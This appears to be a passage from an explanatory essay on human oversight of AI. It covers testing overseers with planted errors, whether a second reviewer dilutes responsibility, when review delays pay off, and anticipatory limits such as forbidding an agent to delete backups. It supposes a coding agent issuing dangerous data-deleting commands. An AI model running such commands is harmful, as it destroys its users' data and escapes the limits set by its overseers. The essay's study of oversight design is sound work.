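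Even when the duties apply, authorities may struggle to enforce them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. It is much easier for an inspector to confirm that overseers have attended a course than that they catch faults. Testing overseers with planted errors could provide some of the missing evidence, and Laux suggests that technical standards should make organisations disclose how well their overseers perform.

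### Does a second overseer dilute responsibility?

Overseers may check less carefully if they know someone else will check too. Suppose a user who misses 40% of faults when working alone relaxes and misses 60% once an outsider joins. If the outsider misses 50% and their misses are unrelated, 30% of faults get past both, so the second overseer still helps. But if the outsider also relaxes and misses 70%, 42% get past both, which is more than the user missed alone.

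One workshop participant felt safer making decisions because they could share responsibility for the outcome. Feeling safer could help someone object, or make them less careful. Another group insisted that a person had to be responsible for each grade.

Gaube and colleagues recommend giving each person explicit tasks and responsibilities. A radiologist could be responsible for the diagnosis, a second reader for an independent reading, and a safety officer for the tool's error rate. The hospital could plant errors to score each reader separately. Random review also gives the user less reason to relax. If the user knows that an outsider will see only one case in 20, but not which one, the user can't count on the outsider to catch a mistake.

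### Do outsiders slow down urgent decisions?

A radiologist can't wait until tomorrow for a second opinion on a possible bleed. She should act, and an outsider can review the case afterwards. For decisions that can wait, delay is worthwhile if

p × m × h × cost of a fault > cost of the delay

where *p* is the share of outputs that are faulty, *m* is the share of faults that the user misses, and *h* is the share of those that the outsider would catch. Suppose 0.5% of a coding agent's commands are dangerous, the user misses 40% of these and the outsider would catch half of the ones the user misses. The outsider then prevents one accident per 1,000 commands. If an accident costs 50 hours of work, review saves three minutes per command on average, so a five-minute wait is not worth it. But if 5% of commands that delete data are dangerous, reviewing only those saves 30 minutes each.

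Outsiders can also do some of their work in advance. Faas and colleagues describe *anticipatory oversight*, in which people set limits on a system before it runs. For example, an outside security team could forbid an agent to delete a company's backups, and the developer still wouldn't have to wait for approval of ordinary commands. Developers who know how the agent fails could suggest which limits to set. Faas and colleagues say researchers have not yet studied this kind of oversight empirically, so nobody knows how often such limits would block legitimate work or miss an unexpected danger.
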